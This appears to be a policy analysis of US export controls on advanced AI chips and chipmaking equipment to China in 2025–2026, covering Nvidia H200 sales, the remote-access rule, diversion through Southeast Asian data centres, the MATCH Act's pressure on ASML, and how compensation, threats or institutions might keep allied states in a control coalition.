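By May 2026 Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Officials approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese firms between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

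Beijing was holding up most of the H200 deliveries. It admitted the first in August but required the buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and that several large internet firms had obtained about 10,000 each. The 600,000 count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, which would cover that many chips only at $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either buyers hadn't paid for most of the chips or the count is too high.

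US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips there had already cleared them. The Chinese government was keeping the chips off the mainland because it wanted firms to buy Chinese ones.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. In early December American officials could still license H200 exports case by case, but Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Lifting the remaining US controls might recover only part of Nvidia's lost sales, since Beijing could still refuse the chips.

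### Backsliding or a different judgement?

The January rule was backsliding under any interpretation, but partners also need to know why the US government relaxed the control. It may have done so because of an exporter's losses, while still valuing the control as much as before. Or it may have concluded that the control was less useful than it had thought.

There is plenty of evidence that the US government gave way to Nvidia. Huang lobbied for the sales for months. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve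 H200 sales faster. The government's 25% share gives it a financial interest in each sale, and Trump presented the decision to allow the sales as an agreement with Xi, which makes it look like part of a wider bargain.

The administration itself argues that selling helps the United States more than refusing does. Huang argued that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Kessler said controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", presumably because Chinese developers would keep writing software for American chips. The administration did not give Nvidia everything it wanted, since it refused to let the firm sell China its next generation of chips, Blackwell.

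Some of the best evidence for this second reading is that Beijing kept H200s out even though Chinese firms were short of computing power. It would have little reason to do so unless it thought imports would hold back its own chipmakers. But a US government that wanted to win customers from those chipmakers would hardly add 25% to the price of American chips. Revenue and the bargain with Xi probably influenced Washington's decision at least as much as a new estimate of the control's benefit.

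The US government was also divided. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a stricter rule on renting chips abroad. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this unusual wording suggests that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

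Congress wanted to go further, and by early December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed it in 2026. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), one of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia is not currently allowed to make such sales, so the ban would cost it little at first. The ban would mainly stop the president from offering those chips in a future bargain.

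### What do European officials make of the sales?

Another of the three bills, the MATCH Act, presses allies to match American equipment controls. In November, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the Dutch government had formally rejected it, citing the threat to economic ties with China and its earlier objection about sovereignty. Critics of the bill added that Washington was targeting ASML's machines while Nvidia sold China advanced chips. Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, Dutch and German members of the European Parliament, argued that such selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology.

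This is partly a complaint about fairness. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China in its autumn quarter was close to the roughly €1.9 billion of machines ASML sold there in the third quarter, but those sales made up 2% of Nvidia's revenue, whereas China accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales. The Dutch government also prefers case-by-case licensing to blanket bans, and Washington had adopted case-by-case licensing for the H200 in January. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should be treated more strictly than Nvidia.

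The sales also reduce what the Netherlands gains from its own controls, because China suffers less from lacking the machines to make similar chips if it can buy H200s. The Netherlands still bears the same cost, so the participation condition is harder to meet. If accepting costs helps a leading state recruit partners, as Martin's findings suggest, visibly avoiding them may also drive partners away.

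Washington can reasonably argue that selling chips to China is consistent with withholding the machines that make them. A chip is useful for a few years, and officials can refuse to license the next shipment, but a lithography machine can produce chips for decades. The government could sell chips to take customers from Chinese chipmakers and withhold machines to limit what those chipmakers can produce. But American chip designers would then profit from the policy while toolmakers lost sales.

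Some of those toolmakers are American, and they have their own complaint about servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* gives fairness as one motive for the bill, since ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do repairs that American firms may not. Each side can point to a sale that the other still allows. The European case would be weaker if Nvidia's halt lasted, but one firm's halt is not a government restriction, and Washington could license new sales at any time.

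### A limit for each country

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration tried to set how many advanced chips each country could have. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licensing system that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, could buy chips almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could buy almost none. Most others faced a limit of about 50,000 chips each through 2027. A government could raise its limit by agreeing security terms with the US, and approved data-centre operators could import more.

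Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that licensing officers were to consider the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security conditions the recipient had accepted. A limit on quantity reduces the potential for diversion even where inspection is poor, because a country that can import only 50,000 chips can't pass on 200,000.

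But the rule also restricted countries that nobody had accused of wrongdoing, including Poland and Portugal, two NATO members in the middle group. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some members of Congress had feared that countries facing limits would buy Chinese chips instead.

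The rule was very detailed, but the countries it restricted had never agreed to it, so it is poor evidence on whether agreement on detail lasts. Each government could see from the rule's exact figures how much worse Washington was treating it than its neighbours. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it issued a replacement.

### The countries in between

Chinese firms that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology.

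The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that they know will give firms from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to chips with a combined processing score above 12 million. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved firms.

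Much of the work falls on data centres in these countries, which must find out who owns or controls their customers. If a data centre can't or won't tell the exporter, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Operators that already serve Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS claims that its 2023 rule already covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese firm, so an operator that relied on the earlier advice may now be accused of breaking the law.

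American-owned firms in the five countries do not need the new licence if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. This exception makes sense if American owners are less likely to divert chips, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

Governments have to act too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The US Commerce Department says that if a country tolerates evasion, it may respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List.

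Malaysia and Thailand never joined the coalition, and probably gain little security from slower AI development in China. If they gain almost nothing, even modest policing costs leave them worse off. Washington mostly offers them continued access to chips, not compensation. Its threat to cut off chips is more credible than its old threat to cut off aid to Cold War allies, because Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers. But a government that complies only to keep its supply has a reason to limit its enforcement to what Washington can see.

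Chinese policy adds to the pressure on these countries. Beijing told its firms to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, so the firms must house them in somebody else's data centres.

### Tracing diverted chips

The best-known recent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was a major Nvidia customer. American officials suspect that it helped restricted chips reach China. US intelligence reportedly regarded one of its former executives as a Chinese asset, and the report led to new demands in Congress for stricter controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Beijing denies that she was a spy, and Megaspeed denies breaking US export rules.

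Singapore used its own resources to investigate a possible breach of another country's law. It found too little evidence to prosecute the former executive for espionage, but warned her about inaccurate company disclosures and barred her from returning, according to Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls*.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving. If the middle estimate is about right, American officials approved more than six times as many chips for export in the six months to May 2026 as smugglers moved in all of 2024, although Beijing kept most of the approved chips out.

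The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a newer kind of evidence, a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns don't prove smuggling, because the developers could have rented the chips abroad.

The third bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose between several methods, including electronic location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that the audits need not be random, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for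 them.

Location checks would move some of the policing cost from transit countries to chipmakers and could reveal a breach sooner. But they show only where a chip is, so a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese customer would pass. Enforcing the rule on remote access would still depend on data centres knowing who their customers are.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan loses some business when Nvidia sells less, because TSMC makes the chips, though TSMC can usually find other buyers for its capacity. Taiwan also has to help enforce the controls. American rules require chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the designer is approved or authorized, and the November rule left factories fewer ways to show otherwise. But Taiwan has an unusually strong security interest in limiting Chinese military power, and CSIS notes that it comes closer than other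 partners to China-wide controls on advanced chips.

South Korea's main interest is in high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in every Nvidia H200 chip. US rules from December 2024 restrict exports of this memory. When the US licenses an H200 for China, South Korean memory can enter China inside the chip, but South Korean firms still can't freely sell the same memory to Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

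## What can keep the high-cost member in?

The participation condition compares a member's payoff inside the coalition with its payoff outside. A threat lowers the payoff from staying out, and a payment raises the payoff from joining. A shared institution may not change either payoff much, but it can make a member more confident that the others are complying.

In the earlier example, state C gains 10 a year from full denial and loses 30 in sales. Suppose the benefit rises in proportion to the sales blocked, and state A can apply its own law to C's manufacturer if C refuses to act.

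| What the others do | C's payoff inside | C's payoff outside | C's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | 0 | Stays out |
| A's law blocks half of C's sales | −20 | −10 | Stays out |
| A's law blocks all of C's sales | −20 | −20 | Could go either way |
| The same, and A closes a market worth 5 to C | −20 | −25 | Joins |
| A and B pay C 23 a year | +3 | 0 | Joins |
| They set up a committee that shares data | −20 | 0 | Stays out |

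Even a fully effective foreign law only makes C indifferent between taking part and refusing, because its manufacturer loses the same sales either way. C's choice then depends on smaller considerations, such as whether it would rather issue the licences itself. If the manufacturer can escape the law for half its sales, C still does better by refusing.

The committee does nothing for C, but it may help B, which gains 20 from full denial and pays 10. If B thinks there is an even chance that the others will cheat and leave it with the cost but no benefit, joining is worth nothing to it on average. If shared data raise B's confidence that the others will comply to 90%, joining is worth 8 on average.

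### How the foreign direct product rule works

If ASML ships a lithography machine from the Netherlands to Shanghai, nothing leaves the United States. American law therefore applies only if the shipment has some other connection to the United States.

Under the older test, US law covers a foreign-made machine if controlled American components make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for China. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article, reports that an EUV machine bound for China during President Trump's first term fell below the threshold. Washington could not block it directly, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch export licence lapsed.

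The foreign direct product rule also lets the United States control a foreign-made product because of how it was made. The rule can apply if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory or major component that was itself a product of such technology. Since December 2024, it has been enough for some chipmaking equipment to contain a chip made in this way. If such a machine is going to a country or buyer that the rule covers, the seller needs an American licence, which officials can refuse, unless the exporting country has an exemption, as the Netherlands and Japan do.

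American inspectors have no authority in a Dutch factory, so enforcing the rule depends on what the firm could lose in the United States. The US government can fine it and cut off its supply of American parts. That threat is strong against a firm like ASML, which makes light sources in San Diego for its machines and sells to American chipmakers.

### What would the MATCH Act require?

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* would direct officials to extend US law to the equipment makers of any ally that did not match American controls. Senators introduced the bill in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, later that month.

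Both texts combine two restrictions. One covers certain machines anywhere in China, except at existing foreign-owned factories. The other covers almost any item that US law can reach, including spare parts, but only at designated factories. These include Chinese factories that make advanced chips and factories run by Chinese toolmakers, which would otherwise be the obvious firms to copy ASML's machines.

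| | Senate bill | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Extension | Once, up to 90 days | Once, up to 60 days |
| What triggers US action | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would materially undermine US security | Officials can't certify that every ally has matched |
| Machines covered at a minimum | All DUV immersion machines, some etching and deposition tools, and anything already needing a licence | Entries on the US control list, and anything already under a presumption of denial |
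| Chipmakers covered at all their sites | SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under US restrictions |
| Servicing | Needs a licence, which officials would refuse as a matter of policy | Needs a licence |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The two definitions of servicing are identical and broad enough to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and even advice on good maintenance practice. ASML therefore could not avoid the restriction by keeping its engineers in the Netherlands and advising customers online.

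Both texts restrict servicing at designated facilities and also include it in their definition of countrywide controls, so servicing a covered machine in an ordinary Chinese factory would probably need a licence too. Press accounts are less clear about which servicing jobs need a licence. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), for example, describes the restriction as one on designated facilities.

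The revised House text is stricter than its licence requirement for servicing suggests. It also requires officials to certify each year that they or the allies review servicing applications under the same standard as exports, which is a presumption of denial. The first published version of the bill had told officials to seek a policy of denial from allies. Permission to send an engineer would also be of limited use if officials refused the spare parts.

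The legal basis for controlling a Dutch engineer's work is uncertain. The House text suggests "clarifying" an American rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to service an item they know is involved in a breach of US export law. If ASML sold a machine lawfully years ago, repairing it involves no obvious breach. US officials would have to interpret the rule more broadly or claim jurisdiction based on the parts, and ASML might challenge either in court.

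If an ally does not adopt matching controls, the Commerce Department must act. It can assert jurisdiction over the foreign machines, restrict what foreign firms may do with essential American components, or, under the House text, remove the exemptions. Under that text, officials must also write to the heads of the foreign firms to explain the firms' obligations and the penalties. If the ally later adopts matching controls, the department may lift its own.

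The U.S. House of Representatives text addresses a weakness in the earlier US offer of exemptions, which was that countries with identical control lists can license exports very differently. It requires officials to restore American control within 60 days if they find that an ally has materially weakened its own, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". The ally would therefore have to keep refusing applications as well as keep the rule. It is unclear how officials in Washington would learn of every Dutch licensing decision, and the text gives allies no say in American ones.

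### Which version might become law?

Press reports often give the 150-day deadline, which comes from the original bills. Amuse on X says Amendment 6585, the version senators proposed for the annual defence bill, kept this deadline and the possible 90-day extension. But the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reported in December that allies would have eight months, which matches the House's 240 days.

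At the start of December 2026, Eastland reported that the last committee chair whose consent was needed had agreed to put the MATCH Act in the final defence bill. Congressional leaders had not yet published the text. Eastland's sources said it had changed little, except that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so. The White House had reportedly asked for a narrower bill that exempted the production of older chips.

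As of 4 December, the MATCH Act was not law. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a later attempt could still succeed because Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, is one of the bill's sponsors.

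### The sponsors' case

Supporters argue that American toolmakers obey strict rules while their competitors keep the customers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership* that the bill would create a "level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers". The House text goes further than equal treatment by barring officials from using the extension in ways that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

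The sponsors' argument about fairness is strongest on servicing, since an American engineer needs a licence for repairs that a Dutch engineer may do without one. Their argument about lost sales is weaker. Sales by the five largest toolmakers to Chinese state-owned firms rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, and Amuse on X says this justifies tougher action wherever allies' firms fill orders that American firms can't. But three of the five toolmakers are American, so the total can't show that foreign firms took American business. The committee's figures on restricted buyers are better evidence, although they too overstate how many orders moved from American to foreign firms.

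A separate argument is that denying China the machines would be effective. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) quotes the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, which calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". Chinese chipmakers depend on these machines to make AI processors, and nobody in China yet makes a proven equivalent in volume. According to the Hindustan Times article, industry insiders estimate that about 40% of chips are usable when advanced designs are made on older machines, compared with the usual 80%. If the machines broke down more often, that production would become even more expensive.

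Moolenaar also told the Dutch newspaper FD that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, the Dutch cost of complying is lower than it looks.

### The European case

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill very careless and unnecessary, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США*, a summary of a Politico report. He said rules and agreements already existed, and his government insists that each country should decide its own export policy. According to Zhang, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing in November that his government was trying to stop the bill. The European Union has also objected.

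Dutch conduct suggests that sovereignty matters in its own right and is not just a cover for commercial interest. In 2024 the Dutch government took over from the United States the licensing of ASML's two older immersion models, though ASML gained no obvious market access. A state would do this if it preferred to impose a cost itself rather than have a foreign state impose it.

Germany makes no complete lithography machines, but it is exposed because it supplies parts for them. Politico reported that the bill might also cover Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's main German suppliers. The U.S. House of Representatives text supports this reading. It directs officials to consider optics and lasers as possible chokepoints and defines an "allied supplier country" as one that produces covered equipment, including components. Germany might therefore have to adopt its own controls or face American ones.

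ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. For example, if ASML's service engineers had to leave, their Chinese colleagues would need work and the factories would still need repairs. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times expects that a Chinese firm, Shanghai Aishengna, would hire the staff, take machines apart and study their data. By 2026 Chinese suppliers already had over a quarter of their home market for chipmaking tools, according to the broker Bernstein.

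This argument has limits, because Chinese engineers can already take apart a machine that their employer owns, and knowing how a lens works is far from being able to make one. But a chipmaker has little reason to dismantle a machine that ASML keeps running, and a servicing ban would change that. The ban might therefore reduce output for some years while giving China a better chance of ending its dependence later.

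The third European objection is that China could retaliate. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then break American law if it repaired a machine and Chinese law if it refused. A Dutch rule might not protect ASML, because it would also be foreign to China. After the Nexperia dispute, European governments also have to consider carmakers. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are used in cars and household electronics, and it needs more DUV machines to increase production.

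### How much would ASML lose?

The usual estimate is that a servicing ban would cost ASML $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in revenue. That is plausible because ASML's published figures imply that Chinese customers spent about €1.2 billion on services and upgrades in 2024. The estimate is probably an upper limit for the MATCH Act, because the bill leaves out some foreign-owned factories and officials might approve some repairs.

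IO+ also puts total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. This appears to be roughly a full year of ASML's business in China. ASML's 2025 accounts show that China provided 29.1% of its €32.7 billion net sales, or about €9.5 billion. ASML would lose this much only if it found no other buyers and its Chinese sales of older dry machines also ended, either because of the ban itself or because customers feared further restrictions.

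Two estimates of how many DUV machines China has almost certainly count only immersion machines. IO+ reports that more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories, and the Hindustan Times article cites an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Both figures are minimums, so they could both be right. But neither can include every DUV machine, because ASML sold China nearly 250 lithography machines in 2024 (59% of the 418 it sold of all kinds) and almost 200 the year before.

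Chinese firms' spending on these machines supports this. IO+ puts it at $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026. If the number of machines grew by about 170 in that time, the firms paid around $76 million for each, close to the price of an immersion machine and far above that of most dry ones.

A servicing ban does the most to limit AI chips if it covers the machines in the factories that make those chips. Where the machines are therefore matters more than whether there are 300 or 340 of them, and neither count includes a figure for those factories.

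### Could ASML remove the American parts?

If the United States claimed jurisdiction only through content, ASML could try to replace American components until its machines fell below the threshold. Some replacements exist. For example, the Japanese firm Gigaphoton makes DUV light sources that compete with those from San Diego.

The MATCH Act seems to have been written with this in mind. Both texts reach any foreign-made item with more than zero percent American content, so ASML would have to replace every controlled American part. They also reach machines that contain a chip "presumptively designed or produced" with American technology. A Dutch or German chip would not help if it was designed with American software or made with American tools. ASML would need chips from a supply chain free of American technology, and the closest to that is the one China is trying to build.

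A redesign would also take longer than 240 days, because chipmakers have to test a changed machine before using it in production. ASML would risk its relations with customers in the United States to protect a market that provides about 20% of its sales. Over ten years the incentive is different, because firms that fear American jurisdiction can avoid American suppliers when they design new products, starting with the suppliers whose parts are easy to replace. Each use of the rule may therefore slightly reduce the range of products it covers.

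### Is a fixed deadline a better threat?

A threat works only if the other side expects it to be carried out. No president cut off an ally's aid under the Battle Act, and Reagan gave up the pipeline sanctions within months. The most severe American threat is to cut ASML off from American parts. Carrying it out would again hurt the United States, because American chipmakers need ASML's machines and their new factories in Texas and Arizona would be delayed.

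The MATCH Act tries to solve this by giving officials little discretion. Under the House text, a missing certification triggers American controls, whatever the president thinks of the timing. The Senate bill gives officials more discretion, because they must first certify that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel might delay that certification. The Dutch trade minister has reportedly said that if the bill passes, the Dutch government will ask the administration not to enforce it, so The Hague apparently doubts that enforcement would be automatic.

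Amuse on X argues that a fixed deadline strengthens the threat but weakens every offer that depends on the president's discretion. Suppose Jetten offered to immediately stop servicing the best Dutch machines at several advanced Chinese plants, and to let Washington verify it, in return for case-by-case licensing at older factories. The president might prefer this to a wider ban that took longer to work, but he could accept it only if it had the same practical effect as American controls. So Jetten would have less reason to make the offer and more reason to lobby Congress.

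The article makes a partisan case for presidential power, but its point about bargaining is sound. A member with unusually high costs needs unusual terms, and an equivalence test rules many of them out. The bill does include one such term, an exemption for existing foreign-owned factories in China. This lowers South Korea's cost by protecting Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips there, but the bill offers nothing comparable for ASML.

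Limiting the president's power to lift controls may also help. Allies saw Washington restrict the H20, then allow its sale, then approve the H200. ChinaTalk points out that no future administration could reverse the MATCH Act's controls alone. A Dutch minister who has to defend lost sales could at least say that the next American president would find it hard to trade the restriction away. In the repeated game, that raises the chance that cooperation will last into next year. The five-year expiry in the House text partly weakens this assurance.

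### Paying states to comply: Iraq after 1990

In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. The cost fell very unevenly. Turkey closed the pipelines that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean and lost the transit fees. Jordan got most of its oil from Iraq and exported more goods to Iraq than to any other country.

Article 50 of the UN Charter gives a state with special economic problems from carrying out the Security Council's measures the right to consult the Council about a solution, but it doesn't entitle the state to money. Twenty-one states invoked it over the sanctions on Iraq and together claimed more than $30 billion in losses. The Council's sanctions committee examined their requests and appealed to other governments for help, since it had no fund of its own.

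The money came through a separate group that the United States organized in September 1990. Gulf states, Japan and European countries pledged well over $10 billion, mostly for Egypt, Turkey and Jordan. Washington also wrote off about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt. These payments did not depend only on how much each country lost. Egypt has no border with Iraq, but it sent troops to the coalition. Jordan lost far more relative to its economy, but it had refused to side against Iraq. Saudi Arabia cut off oil supplies to Jordan in September.

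Jordan was helped most by being able to keep importing Iraqi oil at low prices, a trade the sanctions committee took note of but did not stop. This kept Jordan broadly inside the arrangement but left a visible gap in the embargo. Turkey received most of its compensation early, but the embargo lasted until 2003. By the mid-1990s trucks were carrying Iraqi diesel into Turkey in open breach of it, and the authorities let them through. Export controls, like that embargo, have no planned end, so a large payment at the start may buy only a few years of compliance. Annual payments, each made after a year of compliance, would work better.

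### What would it take to compensate ASML?

Compensation has to replace lost profit, not lost sales, because ASML saves the cost of machines it doesn't build. ASML's gross margin averaged about 53% in 2025. The table applies that margin to the estimates above, in billions of dollars a year.

| Restriction | Lost sales | Lost gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing only | 1.0–1.5 | 0.5–0.8 |
| All Chinese business, with three quarters of the machines resold elsewhere | 3.0–3.4 | 1.6–1.8 |
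| All Chinese business, with none resold | 9.0 | 4.8 |

These figures are rough, since margins on repairs and on older machines may differ from the average, but they show that compensation for a servicing ban is affordable. The US government's 25% share of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in the autumn quarter comes to about $0.6 billion. That one quarter's revenue from relaxing the control on Nvidia's sales might have compensated ASML for a year of a servicing ban. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, so nobody could rely on that revenue.

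Neither bill provides money. The U.S. Senate version describes an agreement reached with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable path and would have officials outline some, while the House version would have them report on what incentives they need. Cash for one of Europe's richest companies would be hard to defend to American taxpayers. Washington has more often offered market access, as in its trade agreement with Taiwan, and it could also offer research funding or orders for American factories.

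Whoever offers compensation would also have to decide who receives it. The Dutch government decides whether the Netherlands stays in, and by participating it loses tax revenue, jobs and good relations with Beijing. A payment to ASML would cover only some of these losses.

Verifying the loss would be harder than raising the money. China's share of ASML's sales fell from 36% in 2024 to 29.1% in 2025 and was 19% in the first nine months of 2026. If a ban had started in 2026, ASML could have based its claim on 2024 and blamed the ban for the whole fall, although increased buying by other customers caused much of it. Only ASML knows which Chinese orders it would have won. The claims over Iraq had the same defect, since each government estimated its own losses.

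A firm with guaranteed compensation also has less reason to limit its losses, a problem known as moral hazard. ASML might not try very hard to sell a machine in Taiwan if the coalition would pay for it anyway. If it expected a ban, it might sell more to China beforehand to raise the baseline for its compensation, which would defeat the purpose of the control.

The coalition could avoid both problems by insuring against something that outsiders can verify. It could promise to buy, at 70% of the normal price, any immersion machine that ASML built for China before the ban and could not sell elsewhere within a year. At that price ASML would still prefer an ordinary customer, and inspectors could count the machines. The promise would cost almost nothing as long as customers are queuing for machines. It would become expensive in a downturn, but that is also when the Dutch government would be most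 tempted to let sales resume. For servicing, a fixed yearly fee for each idle machine would avoid arguments about how many repairs it would have needed.

### A club of chip suppliers

The Just Security article on Wassenaar's deadlock argued for a new and smaller arrangement. For chipmaking equipment, its core would have to be the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Germany and South Korea would be natural additions because of the components they make. Supporters of such clubs usually want a common control list, joint review of licences, and shared data on enforcement.

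A common list, under which all three governments restricted the same machines on the same day, would prevent Chinese buyers from stocking up from whichever country acted last, as they did in 2023. But if every member has a veto over what goes on the list, the Netherlands can keep ASML's products off it. Under majority rule, Japan and the United States could vote to close a market that belongs mostly to a Dutch firm, which would make a high-cost member less willing to join unless the members also agreed on how to compensate it for its losses.

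Joint licence review would do more, because members with identical lists can still approve different sales. Under CoCom, any member could object to another's exception. A modern version might let Dutch and American officials see and challenge each other's licences. That would directly address the European complaint about Nvidia. It would also have given the Netherlands and Japan a say over the H200 sales, which Trump negotiated with Xi himself. If only the smaller members submitted to review, the arrangement would differ little from the MATCH Act.

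Data sharing requires less of governments and may be the easiest place to start. Suppose a Chinese buyer fails to get a tool from Applied Materials and orders a similar one from Tokyo Electron through a new subsidiary. Neither government can see the pattern alone. With shared records, they would spot it sooner, which would make cheating less attractive. But toolmakers will not want rivals' governments to see their customer lists, and American officials clearly care how their own firms are doing. A small secretariat could compare the records and report only suspicious matches.

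As Drezner argued, an institution could also relieve pressure at home, since Dutch ministers might find it easier to defend a joint decision than an American request. China would have several governments to punish instead of one. But as the committee in the first table shows, a member that loses from the controls still loses from them when it has meetings and data.

The nearest thing to such a club so far is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to strengthen the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first countries to sign its declaration. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign at the time. Signatories declare that they will work together on investment and secure supplies, and will protect sensitive technology. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. It has no common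 control list, does not require members to refuse licences or stop servicing machines, and sets no penalty for members that sell.

The declaration is low on obligation, precision and delegation, in Abbott and colleagues' terms. It is therefore easy to join, and membership is little evidence of what a country would give up. The declaration might still develop into something stricter, as the ozone convention did, and its investment side could be used for side payments. A country that loses sales in China might be compensated with orders from new factories elsewhere in the group.

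### Which tool fits which cause?

The same forbidden sale can have different causes, and a tool that works for one may be useless or harmful for another.

| Why the member defects | What is most likely to help | What may go wrong with other tools |
|---|---|---|
| It loses more than it gains | Payment, or a narrower control | A threat may get a signature and weak enforcement |
| It gains, but prefers others to bear the cost | A credible threat to block its sales or end the arrangement | Payment rewards it for holding out |
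| It fears that others will cheat | Shared data and joint licence review | Payment doesn't show what others are doing |
| Competitors would replace its sales | A common list with the same start date | A penalty on one member leaves its rivals free to sell |
| It lacks inspectors or legal powers | Training, data and time to pass laws | A deadline may produce rules that nobody enforces |
| It objects to foreign authority | Controls under its own law | The foreign direct product rule makes the objection stronger |
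| It fears retaliation by the target | Joint decisions and a promise of mutual help | Payment to the exporter misses the industries that suffer |

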